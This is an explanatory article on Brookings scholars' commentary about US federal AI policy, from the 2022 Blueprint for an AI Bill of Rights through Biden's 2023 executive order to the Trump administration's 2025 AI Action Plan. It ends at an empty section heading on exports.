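# Brookings commentary on US federal AI policy from Biden to Trump

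## Brookings and the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C. It dates from 1916, according to Ballotpedia's *Brookings Institution*, and describes itself as nonpartisan. Under its *Research independence and integrity policies*, Brookings takes no institutional positions, including on artificial intelligence. Each publication carries only its authors' conclusions, so two Brookings scholars can contradict each other in print.

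Much of Brookings's commentary on federal AI policy comes from a small group, several of whom have worked in government. Nicol Turner Lee directs its Center for Technology Innovation. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. Cameron Kerry was general counsel and, for a time, acting secretary of the Commerce Department under President Obama. Mark MacCarthy was once on the staff of a House committee. Darrell West came from academic political science. Alex Engler later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president; his name does not yet appear in the White House's *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (2023). Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint at OSTP and spoke for that office at Brookings in December 2022. Brookings now lists her as a nonresident senior fellow.

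A statute is a law passed by Congress that binds companies and agencies until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke without Congress. Nonbinding guidance is advice that can legally be ignored. Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, but the White House cannot do so by issuing nonbinding guidance.

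### What the Blueprint asked for

OSTP released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4, 2022. The White House text sets out five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared not to deploy it at all.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Designers should look for disparities between demographic groups, before and after launch, and reduce them.
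- **Data privacy.** Systems should collect only the data that the context strictly requires.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know that an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix an error.

OSTP avoided defining AI in the Blueprint, which instead covered automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the document at OSTP, defended the choice in Justin Hendrix's interview *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). He argued that definitions of AI invite evasion because a company can call the same statistical model AI when selling it and something else when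 dealing with a regulator. Engler, interviewed alongside him, added that many models that decide mortgages and car loans are simple and might not feel like AI to some people.

The Blueprint had no legal force. In the White House's *About this Document* disclaimer, OSTP described it as a white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and does not require anyone to comply.

### Engler's defense

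Much of the press focused on the Blueprint being nonbinding. Hendrix cited coverage in Wired and Protocol that also faulted it for offering few specific recommendations, and other critics called it "toothless." Engler (2022), in *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, thought this complaint missed the point because OSTP has no power to write or enforce rules. That power belongs to the agencies that already regulate credit, hiring, housing and health care. Engler therefore argued that the administration's policy should be judged by those agencies' combined work, which the essay called "quite significant." The essay first ran in Lawfare within about a week of the Blueprint's release, and Brookings carried it on November 21.

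Credit is the clearest example of regulators applying existing law to AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already required lenders to explain a denial, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that this duty holds even when an AI system made the decision. In that one market, a regulator could enforce notice and explanation without relying on a new law or the Blueprint.

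Engler counted five other fields:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had proposed rules on commercial surveillance and had ordered companies to delete algorithms after illegal data practices.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had issued technical guidance on hiring software and disability.
- The Department of Health and Human Services was reviewing racial bias in health care algorithms, with possible action through Medicare to follow.
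- The Department of Education had begun work on AI in teaching.
- The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was leading a multiagency effort on unfair property valuation.

The list includes both completed and promised work. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), the EEOC guidance dated from May 2022, five months before the Blueprint, while the Education Department's recommendations were still to come. Engler acknowledged that the recommendations were not yet finished. He was defending a program spread across the government, whether or not the Blueprint had caused it.

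Engler based his case for the sectoral approach, in which existing agencies regulate AI each in its own field, on the valuation example. Automated valuation models make larger errors in predominantly Black neighborhoods, but human appraisers undervalue homes too, and HUD's plan dealt with both problems. A regulator responsible for AI would have had reason to look only at the software. Engler also thought agencies work harder on problems they choose for themselves, especially when groups they deal with ask for action, as the National Fair Housing Alliance had asked HUD to do. An agency that takes one problem at a time can also hire technologists and learn as it goes.

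Engler contrasted the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. He had worked on the Act in Brussels, according to the EEOC's witness biography, *Alex C. Engler*. The Act was an attempt to write fairly consistent rules for medical devices, elevators, hiring systems and mortgage approval. Engler reasoned that because algorithms can help make nearly any decision, universal rules for algorithms are close to universal rules for all decisions. He also expected many European regulators to suddenly become responsible for overseeing AI across a whole sector. At the December panel he called the Act's passage practically guaranteed, and the EU adopted it in 2024, showing that the "incredibly hard" task was possible. Whether the American approach produced better rules depends on whether agencies wrote them.

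### Where agencies had done little

Engler listed many gaps in what federal agencies had done. The Education Department had announced nothing on the algorithms that set the price of college for many students. The Blueprint says that continuous surveillance should not be used at work where it is likely to limit people's rights, but the Labor Department's only project concerned the surveillance of union organizing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration was absent. Venkatasubramanian was more generous, telling Hendrix that there was "a lot of rich thinking" about worker surveillance inside the Labor Department, but Engler was counting actions.

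Federal law enforcement had announced nothing, and no law enforcement official spoke at the launch. At the Brookings event transcribed in *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Engler described the weakness of his preferred approach: "if the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing."

Engler wanted the White House to coordinate the agencies by spreading knowledge between them, finding the obstacles they share, and pressing the slow ones to act. AI research had a dedicated federal task force and AI commerce had an advisory committee, but AI regulation had neither. The Blueprint also listed no next steps for the White House itself. Engler gave two examples of what happens when nobody follows up, both inherited from the last weeks of the first Trump administration.

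Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 required civilian agencies to catalog their unclassified uses of AI. The Federal Chief Information Officers Council wrote the instructions and required only three answers: the department, the system's name and a description. Almost every department answered only those. An agency that used software to flag suspicious benefit claims could complete its entry with its own name, the product's name and "flags suspicious claims." A claimant whose payments had stopped would not learn what data the software used, what it predicted, whether a contractor had built it, or whether they could opt out. Engler cites an estimate that contractors build 33 percent of government AI systems. The White House nonetheless listed the inventories among its achievements on the day the Blueprint launched. Venkatasubramanian, by then out of government, called the agencies' record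 on orders like this one a failure and partly blamed the questions, saying that if you ask basic ones, "you'll get basic answers."

The other example was a directive from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also issued in December 2020, which asked agencies to document how their existing regulatory powers might apply to AI. Education, Transportation, HUD, Labor, Justice, Agriculture and Interior did not respond. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no relevant authority, although it has regulated air quality models since 1978. The Energy Department reported no information, although it regulates the efficiency of appliances and buildings that increasingly run on AI. Only Health and Human Services answered meaningfully, identifying 12 statutes that gave it authority over AI systems, along with the information it was already collecting and the uses it was watching.

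Engler acknowledged that the new administration had inherited understaffed agencies and a pandemic. His second example is also weakened by a fact he does not discuss in this light, which is that HUD ignored the directive but led the valuation work he admired most. An agency's failure to file OMB paperwork is poor evidence that it is doing nothing about algorithms, though it leaves outsiders unable to tell.

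### The police exemption and the call for a statute

After the panel, Turner Lee's center at Brookings published its own assessment, *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*. It shares Engler's preference for sectoral rules but pushes much harder for enforcement. It argues that companies that profit from opaque systems are unlikely to regulate themselves, and that legislation "might be the only way to make these rights stick." It credits at least a dozen agencies with "binding guidance," but its two examples, an FTC guide for businesses and Food and Drug Administration principles on machine learning in medical devices, are both advisory.

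The center objects mainly to the exemption for police. Under the disclaimer, the principles place no limits on what agencies may lawfully do, and OSTP specifically named policing, national security and intelligence work. The ACLU raised the same objection. The Blueprint is nonbinding, so the dispute is over the signal the exemption sends. Jerome Greco, who supervises digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, told the panel that police agencies are used to escaping accountability and that an explicit exemption emboldens them. He conceded that they might well have ignored the principles anyway. Harlan Yu of the advocacy group Upturn was "extremely troubled" by the exemption but thought it was politically necessary to get the document published at all.

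Greco also described a harm that existing law does not address. Police run an image through facial recognition software and get a possible match. They place that person's photograph in a lineup with lookalikes, and a witness picks it out. Prosecutors then present the witness's identification in court but not the software match. Because the match is not evidence, the defense gets no hearing on it and cannot cross-examine anyone about it. Greco said a statute could change that. OSTP wrote that notice "may not be appropriate" where it would expose police sources and methods, although the Blueprint's notice principle would otherwise seem to apply here. For such situations, OSTP pointed to existing safeguards, including Executive Order 13960, the order that had produced the three-question inventory.

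The panelists disagreed about how much agencies could do with their existing powers. Turner Lee doubted that civil rights law, written before the digital economy, can handle systems whose workings are hidden from the people they harm, and her center's piece proposed a new commission to examine the question. Yu thought many agencies already had the authority they needed but had not used it. For instance, the FTC and the CFPB could treat discrimination as an unfair practice. Engler's view was somewhere in between. He had told Hendrix that the FTC can demand data from whole groups of companies but the EEOC cannot, and that the EEOC can act against an employer that uses a hiring tool but not against the vendor that sells it. Venkatasubramanian pointed to a partial workaround, which is that the Labor Department can set hiring rules for federal contractors. In 2023, Engler made a legislative proposal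 to address this gap in powers.

Friedler, speaking for OSTP, emphasized prevention. She said that testing and monitoring are already normal practice in software engineering, and that the administration wanted companies to add checks for disparities before anyone had to go to court. She expected trustworthy AI to become a competitive advantage, and met little disagreement because nobody on the stage opposed the Blueprint and no company was represented.

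### Whether the departments followed it

A year after the release, three researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University went looking for results. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of the 15 federal departments, asking whether each had mentioned the Blueprint by name and whether it had done work in line with at least one of the five principles after October 2022. Five departments had named it: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work that fitted. (The count is a little loose, since the paper names only two exceptions.)

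Much of the departments' work that matched the Blueprint had begun earlier or had another evident cause. Health and Human Services had published an AI strategy in January 2021, and the Defense Department had a framework of AI principles in 2019. The Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022, but did so under Executive Order 13960. ChatGPT had appeared the month before, and public alarm about it gave departments another motive unrelated to OSTP. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's effect on departments was "limited to non-existent," while admitting that public records cannot show influence that officials had no reason to write down.

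The study is a lopsided test of Engler's claims because the FTC, the EEOC and the CFPB, which account for half of his six fields, sit outside the 15 departments it covers. The paper mentions a joint statement on automated discrimination that all three issued with the Justice Department in April 2023, but it does not systematically review their work. It also reports no sign that HUD had focused on algorithmic bias before the Blueprint, though Engler's favorite example was a HUD-led plan that called for regulating valuation software. A department-by-department search can apparently miss work done through an interagency plan.

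His claim that agencies were making progress therefore holds, at least in the fields where they had already chosen to act. There is less support for his hope that the Blueprint would be a first step toward White House coordination, because departments mostly carried on with what they were doing. This did not surprise Lage and colleagues, who noted that departments have to respond to an executive order but not to a paper from an advisory office. President Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023, the month Lage's team began its search.

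## The October 2023 executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Unlike the Blueprint, it bound federal agencies. It also placed a legal duty on the developers of the largest AI models.

### What the order required

The companies' duty covered "dual-use foundation models," meaning powerful general-purpose models that could also pose serious risks to security or public safety. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring developers to report on:

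- **Training.** What they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights.** Who held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that help determine its outputs, and how the holder guarded them.
- **Red-team tests.** What happened when testers tried to get dangerous behavior out of the model, such as help with making biological weapons.

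The order set temporary thresholds, which Commerce could change. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mostly biological sequences. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, and a cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days.

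Companies had to inform the government, but they did not need its permission to train or release a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on red-team testing, companies only had to report the results of tests they had chosen to run.

Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies. Those that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year. The Treasury had to write a report on AI and cybersecurity at financial institutions. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance on the government's use of AI, and the guidance had to require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Agencies reported completing all of the order's 90-day tasks, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

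### Praise, and the complaint about voluntary standards

The week the order came out, Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* collected short reactions from 14 scholars. Most welcomed the order. Kerry thought it might be the longest and most detailed executive order in history, and called it "full mobilization of the federal government around AI." Wheeler admired how quickly the administration had moved and saw a sharp break with Washington's hands-off approach to social media.

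Kerry also expected the order to strain agencies' ability to master AI, and called its "talent surge," a drive to hire AI specialists, an early test. Agencies got new hiring powers. But many of the recruits were still on probation, and therefore easy to dismiss, when the Trump administration began shrinking the federal workforce in February 2025, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*.

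Turner Lee praised the order for making nondiscrimination part of how agencies buy and use AI. She asked how anyone would identify a civil rights violation inside an opaque system, who would decide whether to punish it, and what recourse the victim would have. In a podcast that week, Brookings' *Unpacking President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence* (2023), she added that federal agencies are not the AI users people worry about most. This is a serious limit, because rules for agencies do little about private lenders or landlords. A year later, she was still asking how officials would identify and remedy violations.

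The economist Anton Korinek was more interested in the most advanced "frontier" systems. He had called for regulating them in a coalition paper earlier that year. He welcomed the order, which was close to his own position, and wrote that he would "sleep a little better tonight." He still wanted more preparation for the possibility that AI would soon be able to do virtually all white-collar work.

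MacCarthy and Wheeler made the main criticism, that the order depended too heavily on voluntary standards. MacCarthy favored the sectoral approach and was glad that Biden had not created an AI regulator, but he objected that existing agencies got no new powers outside national security. Commerce would develop standards for watermarking AI-generated content, for example, but only government agencies would have to follow them. Wheeler likewise thought that "the president's mandatory authority runs dry" after a few enforceable steps.

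Wheeler and MacCarthy differed on how much of this was Biden's fault. Wheeler thought the president had gone as far as existing law allowed and that the rest was up to Congress. MacCarthy thought the order should at least have told Congress which powers the agencies lacked, and suggested Engler's proposal as a starting point. The only such gap the order identified was the lack of a privacy law. MacCarthy's argument is stronger, since a president needs no legal authority to ask Congress for a law.

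He does overlook one provision. The order told White House officials to work with agencies on making AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory. The Department of Homeland Security first had up to 180 days to build NIST's framework into those guidelines, and the officials then had 240 days to act. If the department used all 180, the deadline fell in late December 2024, four weeks before Biden left office.

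Brookings' *Toward international cooperation on AI governance* argued that voluntary standards could also spread through federal purchasing, because the US government buys so much that companies would have reason to converge on its standards. It added that international standards bodies would probably develop many of them further. Federal purchasing has this effect only while agencies keep asking for the standards. Wheeler had warned that the next president could overturn the order "with the stroke of a pen," and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

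### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president place demands on industry for national defense. Wheeler called this the most consequential part of the order because the Act gave the president power to mandate and enforce. MacCarthy contrasted it with the voluntary measures elsewhere and noted that an administration official had threatened to take companies to court if necessary. Neither discussed whether the Act allowed this use. Wheeler did see a practical limit, since anyone with a "beefy laptop" could still modify free open-source models.

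John Villasenor called the order a "problematic expansion" of the Act, which Congress had passed to help the country produce goods and services needed for national security. He argued that presidents had since stretched it well beyond that purpose, and that Biden was now using it to build "a comprehensive new regulatory framework" for companies developing large models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, later argued similarly that collecting information has no connection to the Act's traditional goals, such as boosting production and stockpiling.

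The Act's history supports Villasenor's argument more than its text does. Rozenshtein, a law professor and nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Biden relied on Title VII, which contains the Act's power to gather information. Commerce had long surveyed the defense industry. It ran a pilot survey under the order in 2024, and that September it proposed amending its existing survey rules to make AI reporting a standing requirement (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024).

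"Comprehensive" also seems too strong a word for a reporting duty that left companies free to release what they liked. Villasenor is more convincing when he quotes the order's demand for information "on an ongoing basis," including about training that companies were only planning. That demand goes much further than an occasional survey of suppliers.

His other objection was about security. The government would be collecting information on who held the weights of the most powerful models, how those weights were protected, and the location and capacity of the largest computing clusters. Villasenor called this "a target list for any geopolitical adversary" planning espionage or a large cyberattack, and he doubted that the government could keep it safe. His argument depends on a prediction about government security, and he did not weigh the risk of a breach against what officials would learn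 from the reports. But Wheeler and MacCarthy did not answer it. The legislation they wanted could settle the legal objection but not this one, because authorization by Congress would not make the database less attractive to steal.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had in mind Title I, which can force companies to accept contracts and is far more coercive than anything Biden had used. Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI, though it did not settle what the government may demand. This partly supports Villasenor's worry, since a modest use of the Act had become a precedent for a much bigger one.

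Hegseth instead designated the company a "supply-chain risk." In *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026), Brookings fellow Stephanie Pell called the fight "a terrible way to make public policy" and said Congress should decide how the government uses AI in surveillance and weapons.

### Finance, market power and disinformation

Aaron Klein pointed out in 2023 that the order never mentioned the banking and financial market regulators and asked the Treasury for just one report. This surprised him because bank regulators had failed to spot obvious problems at Silicon Valley Bank that spring. He also worried that newer AI credit models would face strict standards while FICO, the dominant credit score, stayed exempt.

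In a second set of reactions, published around the order's first anniversary (Brookings, 2024), Klein called the Treasury's response "the gold standard." Besides producing its report, the department had brought all the financial regulators together for a two-day symposium and asked the public for information on how financial firms use AI. Klein did not return to FICO, and he now described the exclusion of independent regulators as common practice in executive orders, which considerably weakens his original complaint about it. His praise also needs some discounting, because Brookings co-hosted the symposium and Klein conceded that it remained to be seen what the regulators would do.

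Courtney Radsch objected that the order did not address the power of the largest technology companies. They already controlled much of the data, chips and cloud computing that AI depends on, yet the order only "encouraged" the FTC to use its rulemaking powers. The FTC is also an independent agency, so the practice Klein described probably explains the mild wording. In 2024 Radsch credited agencies with completing 150 requirements but thought the order had done little about the companies' monopoly power. She wanted the government to treat cloud providers as public utilities, which is well beyond what an executive order could do.

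West thought the order did too little about disinformation. In Brookings' 2023 collection, he predicted "a tsunami of disinformation in the 2024 elections," made worse by generative AI. He argued that a close, high-stakes race gave foreign governments and domestic groups strong incentives to interfere. He also cited false material about the Israel-Hamas war, but his examples were old videos presented as new and footage from other regions, neither of which requires AI.

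Two days after the election, West wrote in Brookings' *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024) that the campaign had been "rife with organized efforts" to mislead voters. One was a Russian-made video of a man posing as a Haitian immigrant who had voted in two Georgia counties. The Hill's *Disinformation from adversaries and Americans swamped 2024 election* also reported that foreign influence efforts had reached a new high. Axios' *Measuring disinformation in elections is becoming outdated* (2024) reported nearly the opposite, that not much unusual had happened. One expert it quoted called the election "a nothing burger," but said advance preparation might be the reason.

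West was right that there would be plenty of disinformation, but the evidence that AI was behind it is much weaker. In *How election misinformation thrived online during the 2024 presidential race*, Brice (2024) recalled on election day that many people had dreaded an "AI election." Brice listed three sources of misinformation: foreign bot accounts, advertising backed by billionaires, and the candidates themselves. West cited polls suggesting that false claims had changed how people saw the candidates, but such polls cannot easily distinguish voters who were persuaded by a false claim from voters who believed it because they already disliked the candidate. He had wanted Congress to require disclosure of AI-generated content in campaign communications, which would not have addressed candidates' own false statements.

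### The OMB guidance

For Kerry, looking back in the Brookings anniversary review, perhaps the most consequential product of the order was OMB's guidance to agencies, issued in March 2024. The guidance singled out two kinds of AI system:

- **Rights-impacting** systems significantly affect civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity or access to critical government resources.
- **Safety-impacting** systems significantly affect human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

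Friedler liked that OMB had not only defined these categories but also listed uses that agencies had to presume fell into them. Software that screened job applicants or monitored public housing tenants counted as rights-impacting, for instance, and software that controlled the movements of workplace robots counted as safety-impacting. Agencies had to test both kinds under the conditions in which they would use them. For rights-impacting systems, they also had to look for disparities between demographic groups and reduce them.

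The order had told OMB to draw on the Blueprint for these practices, so agencies had to follow some of the advice Friedler had helped write at OSTP. The list of rights-impacting uses included software that identifies criminal suspects. That narrowed the gap the Blueprint had left around policing, but only for federal agencies, and it did not cover the local police lineups Greco had described.

Kerry expected the guidance to influence the wider market because agencies would demand compliance from the companies they buy from. OMB issued separate guidance on procurement in October 2024. Kerry also noted that the earlier guidance's risk categories resemble the "high-risk" ones in the EU's AI Act, and saw "significant transatlantic alignment." The two governments agreed on much of what counts as risky, but the EU law regulates companies directly, whereas OMB could influence them only as suppliers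 to the government.

Friedler doubted that agencies would comply. They had until December 1, 2024, but they could get waivers and extensions, or interpret the guidance narrowly so that fewer systems counted. Their record was also poor. In its 2023 inventory, which the 2020 Trump order required, the Justice Department listed only four uses of AI. None was facial recognition, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found that the department used it extensively. Such omissions are a bigger problem than waivers, which agencies have to request, because outsiders may never know that the safeguards should have applied to an unlisted system.

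### National security and autonomous weapons

OMB's guidance did not cover national security systems. The order had called for a separate memorandum on those, which Biden issued on October 24, 2024, as the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Kerry focused on the accompanying framework, which prohibits some uses of AI, such as tracking people because they exercised protected rights, and generally requires human judgment in intelligence work that uses AI. Kerry again saw a resemblance to the EU's approach.

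MacCarthy called the memorandum "a missed opportunity" because its only reference to lethal autonomous weapons was a mention of an earlier Political Declaration on military AI. Almost 60 countries had signed that declaration, but it committed them to little more than following international law and overseeing AI weapons "appropriately." The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons operating without human control or oversight. MacCarthy wanted the United States to help negotiate such a treaty because he thought one was coming anyway.

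Kerry and MacCarthy were judging different parts of the policy, so both can be right. The framework placed real limits on surveillance but did not resolve the hardest question about weapons, and neither did Congress. Rozenshtein blames the 2026 dispute on the lack of substantive legislation on military AI, which left Anthropic trying to preserve its limits on autonomous weapons through a contract.

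### What became of the chief AI officers

The order gave chief AI officers two jobs that can conflict, promoting AI within their agencies and managing its risks. The post outlasted the order, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, but the balance between the two jobs has shifted. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) concluded that the officers' interagency council was meant to coordinate oversight under Biden, but is more concerned with getting AI into use quickly under Trump.

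The study's best evidence is the change in White House orders and OMB memos. It also found that 89 percent of the Trump council's members came from government jobs, compared with 19 percent of Biden's. This comparison is weak because the study classified Biden's 17 members by the job they held before joining and Trump's nine by their current job. Officials on a federal council will mostly have government jobs while they serve, whatever they did before.

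In October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* looked at 27 former chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. So the order does not yet seem to have created a new profession of AI oversight. Career moves are weak evidence of how well the officers managed risk, and an agency's list of AI systems, if complete, would be better evidence.

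## The Trump reversal and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of many listed in a document titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions," according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Three days later, Trump signed a short AI order of his own. It directed agencies to review their existing AI work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, and senior officials to write a new national plan. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, reported that the order also called for AI "free from ideological bias." That goal later became the most disputed part of the plan.

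Technology executives welcomed the change without saying much about what Biden had got wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the AI company Scale, called the 2023 order too long but would not name anything harmful in it, and said he strongly agreed with parts of it. The day after the repeal, Kevin Frazier published *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025) in Lawfare, which the Lawfare Institute publishes in cooperation with Brookings. He expected the new administration to care less about safeguards and more about speeding up AI development, a forecast that held for about sixteen months.

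### What survived the repeal

Brookings commentary in 2024 raised the possibility that the agencies' work would survive a repeal. Some of it did, mostly measures that had a basis other than the order.

The reporting requirement for developers of the largest models did not last, and Commerce never finished the standing rule it had proposed. Trump's freeze on unfinished regulations also stopped a related proposal from January 2024, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*.

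The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration had set up the institute inside NIST on the same day as the 2023 order, but separately from it. In January 2025 the institute's future was unclear, although it had its own legal foundation, as The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* pointed out. The institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

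The OMB guidance is the best test of the prediction, because it applied to every agency. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with two memos, one on using AI and one on buying it. The White House fact sheet presented them as a fundamental shift from Biden's approach, according to *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But the main memo kept much of the earlier guidance. It still regulates riskier systems, now called "high-impact," and still lists uses that agencies must presume fall into that category. That list was the feature Friedler had liked most. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* counts it among the points on which the two administrations agree.

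Some details became stricter and others looser. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, agencies must now disclose any waivers they grant, which partly answers Friedler's worry that they would use waivers to escape the rules. But OMB dropped election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent from the list. It also postponed the compliance deadline to April 15, 2026, after which agencies had to shut down any noncompliant high-impact system.

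Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating AI in the US Government* is much more negative, reporting that the provisions on equity, civil rights and the environment are gone and that OMB ignores NIST's work. The accounts are compatible, because OMB could keep its risk-management procedures but apply them to fewer harms. So the prediction was fairly accurate about how agencies manage their own AI, but inaccurate about civil rights and the one binding duty that the 2023 order had placed on AI developers.

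### The administration's case for its plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. A week later, *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) collected 14 reactions from Brookings scholars.

The administration's case rests on a race with China. According to the plan's opening, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military advantages. On that view, any rule that slows American companies hurts the whole country. Vice President J.D. Vance had warned in Paris in February that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." Alongside deregulation, the plan called for agencies to share information about threats, help fix AI-specific vulnerabilities and evaluate the national security risks of frontier models. It also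 promised good jobs for American workers.

### AI free from ideological bias

Under the plan, the government should buy only AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas." Friedler thought this requirement interfered with speech, contrary to the plan's stated aim of defending it. Every AI company already decides what its systems may say by choosing training data and filtering out some outputs. Friedler did not think companies always choose well. In her research, OpenAI's moderation system was likely to block television violence, even in PG-rated superhero cartoons. But she held that such decisions are "not for the government to make," whether it wants to forbid content or require it.

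One reply to Friedler's objection is that the government is only choosing its own software, as any customer may. Biden's guidance also put conditions on what agencies bought. But the objection is stronger if companies would rather build one model for everyone than a separate one for the government, because federal preferences would then shape what everyone else uses. Kerry had counted on this effect when he praised Biden's purchasing rules.

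Turner Lee argued that the goal is nearly impossible because models learn from online text full of historical and social bias, and developers build their own values into the design. Models for credit or health care must also distinguish between groups of consumers to decide who is eligible. She objected to the plan's removal of references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and wanted the government to fund more representative datasets instead.

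Her argument also weakens the case for Biden's policy, since no agency could have removed all bias from its systems either. But an agency can measure whether software rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than another, and can reduce the gap. Nobody has a comparable way to measure "objective truth" on a contested political question, so an official would have to decide what counts as true.

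Klein and Jude Poirier called the goal of unbiased AI "laudable" but thought the plan ignored the discrimination already present in financial data. They also returned to Klein's concern about FICO. They gave the administration credit for letting mortgage lenders use other scores through the Federal Housing Finance Agency, but it had also dismantled the CFPB, the agency that oversees FICO. They went too far in suggesting that racial bias in large language models had likely contributed to 50 years of stagnant Black homeownership, because those models have existed for only a small part of that time. Their point about the CFPB is much stronger, because the sectoral approach that Engler defended offers borrowers little if the agency responsible for credit cannot enforce the law.

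### Work for agencies that were shrinking

Several scholars supported the work the plan assigned to agencies but doubted that the agencies would have enough staff to do it. Raj Korpan made the most detailed case. The plan called for the National Science Foundation (NSF) to lead new AI research labs, build places to test AI in realistic conditions, and expand a program that gives researchers computing power, which had begun as a pilot under Biden's order. But the administration had canceled more than 1,600 active NSF grants and was withholding billions of dollars that Congress had authorized. Korpan's grant figure covers work ranging from science education to basic AI research, so it does not measure how much AI work was lost.

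Chinasa Okolo, who had recently finished a doctorate in computer science, raised the same conflict over the NSF's budget. She wanted new fellowships for graduate students, but the plan focused on AI talent inside the government. West called the plan's objectives "noble" but noted that universities were losing grants and that foreign students faced new obstacles. Universities helped produce the internet and much else that US technology companies depend on.

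Pell had a similar concern about security. The plan relied on Homeland Security, NIST, Commerce and the intelligence agencies to recruit leading researchers and evaluate advanced models, just after the administration had dismissed large numbers of federal workers and demoralized many who stayed. She said only that it was unclear whether the agencies could do this. CAISI's 2026 agreements are weak evidence that they could, since companies were still willing to submit models for testing, but the agreements don't show that the government has enough skilled people to test those models well.

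### Competition and copyright

Wheeler agreed with the plan's opening claim about the largest AI ecosystem but thought the plan would fail to produce one. In his view, innovation depends on competition, which the plan had no policy to protect. He expected less oversight to let the dominant companies write their own rules, which would discourage challengers and eventually help foreign rivals. He also rejected "onerous" regulation and asked for flexible oversight proportionate to risk.

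Radsch had already criticized Biden's order for leaving the largest companies' power alone, so Trump's plan continued a weakness rather than reversing a policy. Wheeler also gave no weight to the plan's support for open-source models, which a smaller company can adapt without paying to train its own. These models help less with cloud computing, where a few large companies still control the supply.

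The plan did not mention the use of copyrighted work to train AI, which Judy Wang and Turner Lee saw as another advantage for large companies. In his launch speech, Trump said that paying for every piece of training data was "not doable" and that China was not doing it. Wang and Turner Lee took the omission and the speech together as reassurance that companies could keep using such material without political or legal trouble. It is plausible that companies would avoid political trouble, but the legal reassurance is doubtful because copyright owners can sue without the president's approval, and judges will decide what counts as fair use.

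### Exports and AI sovereignty

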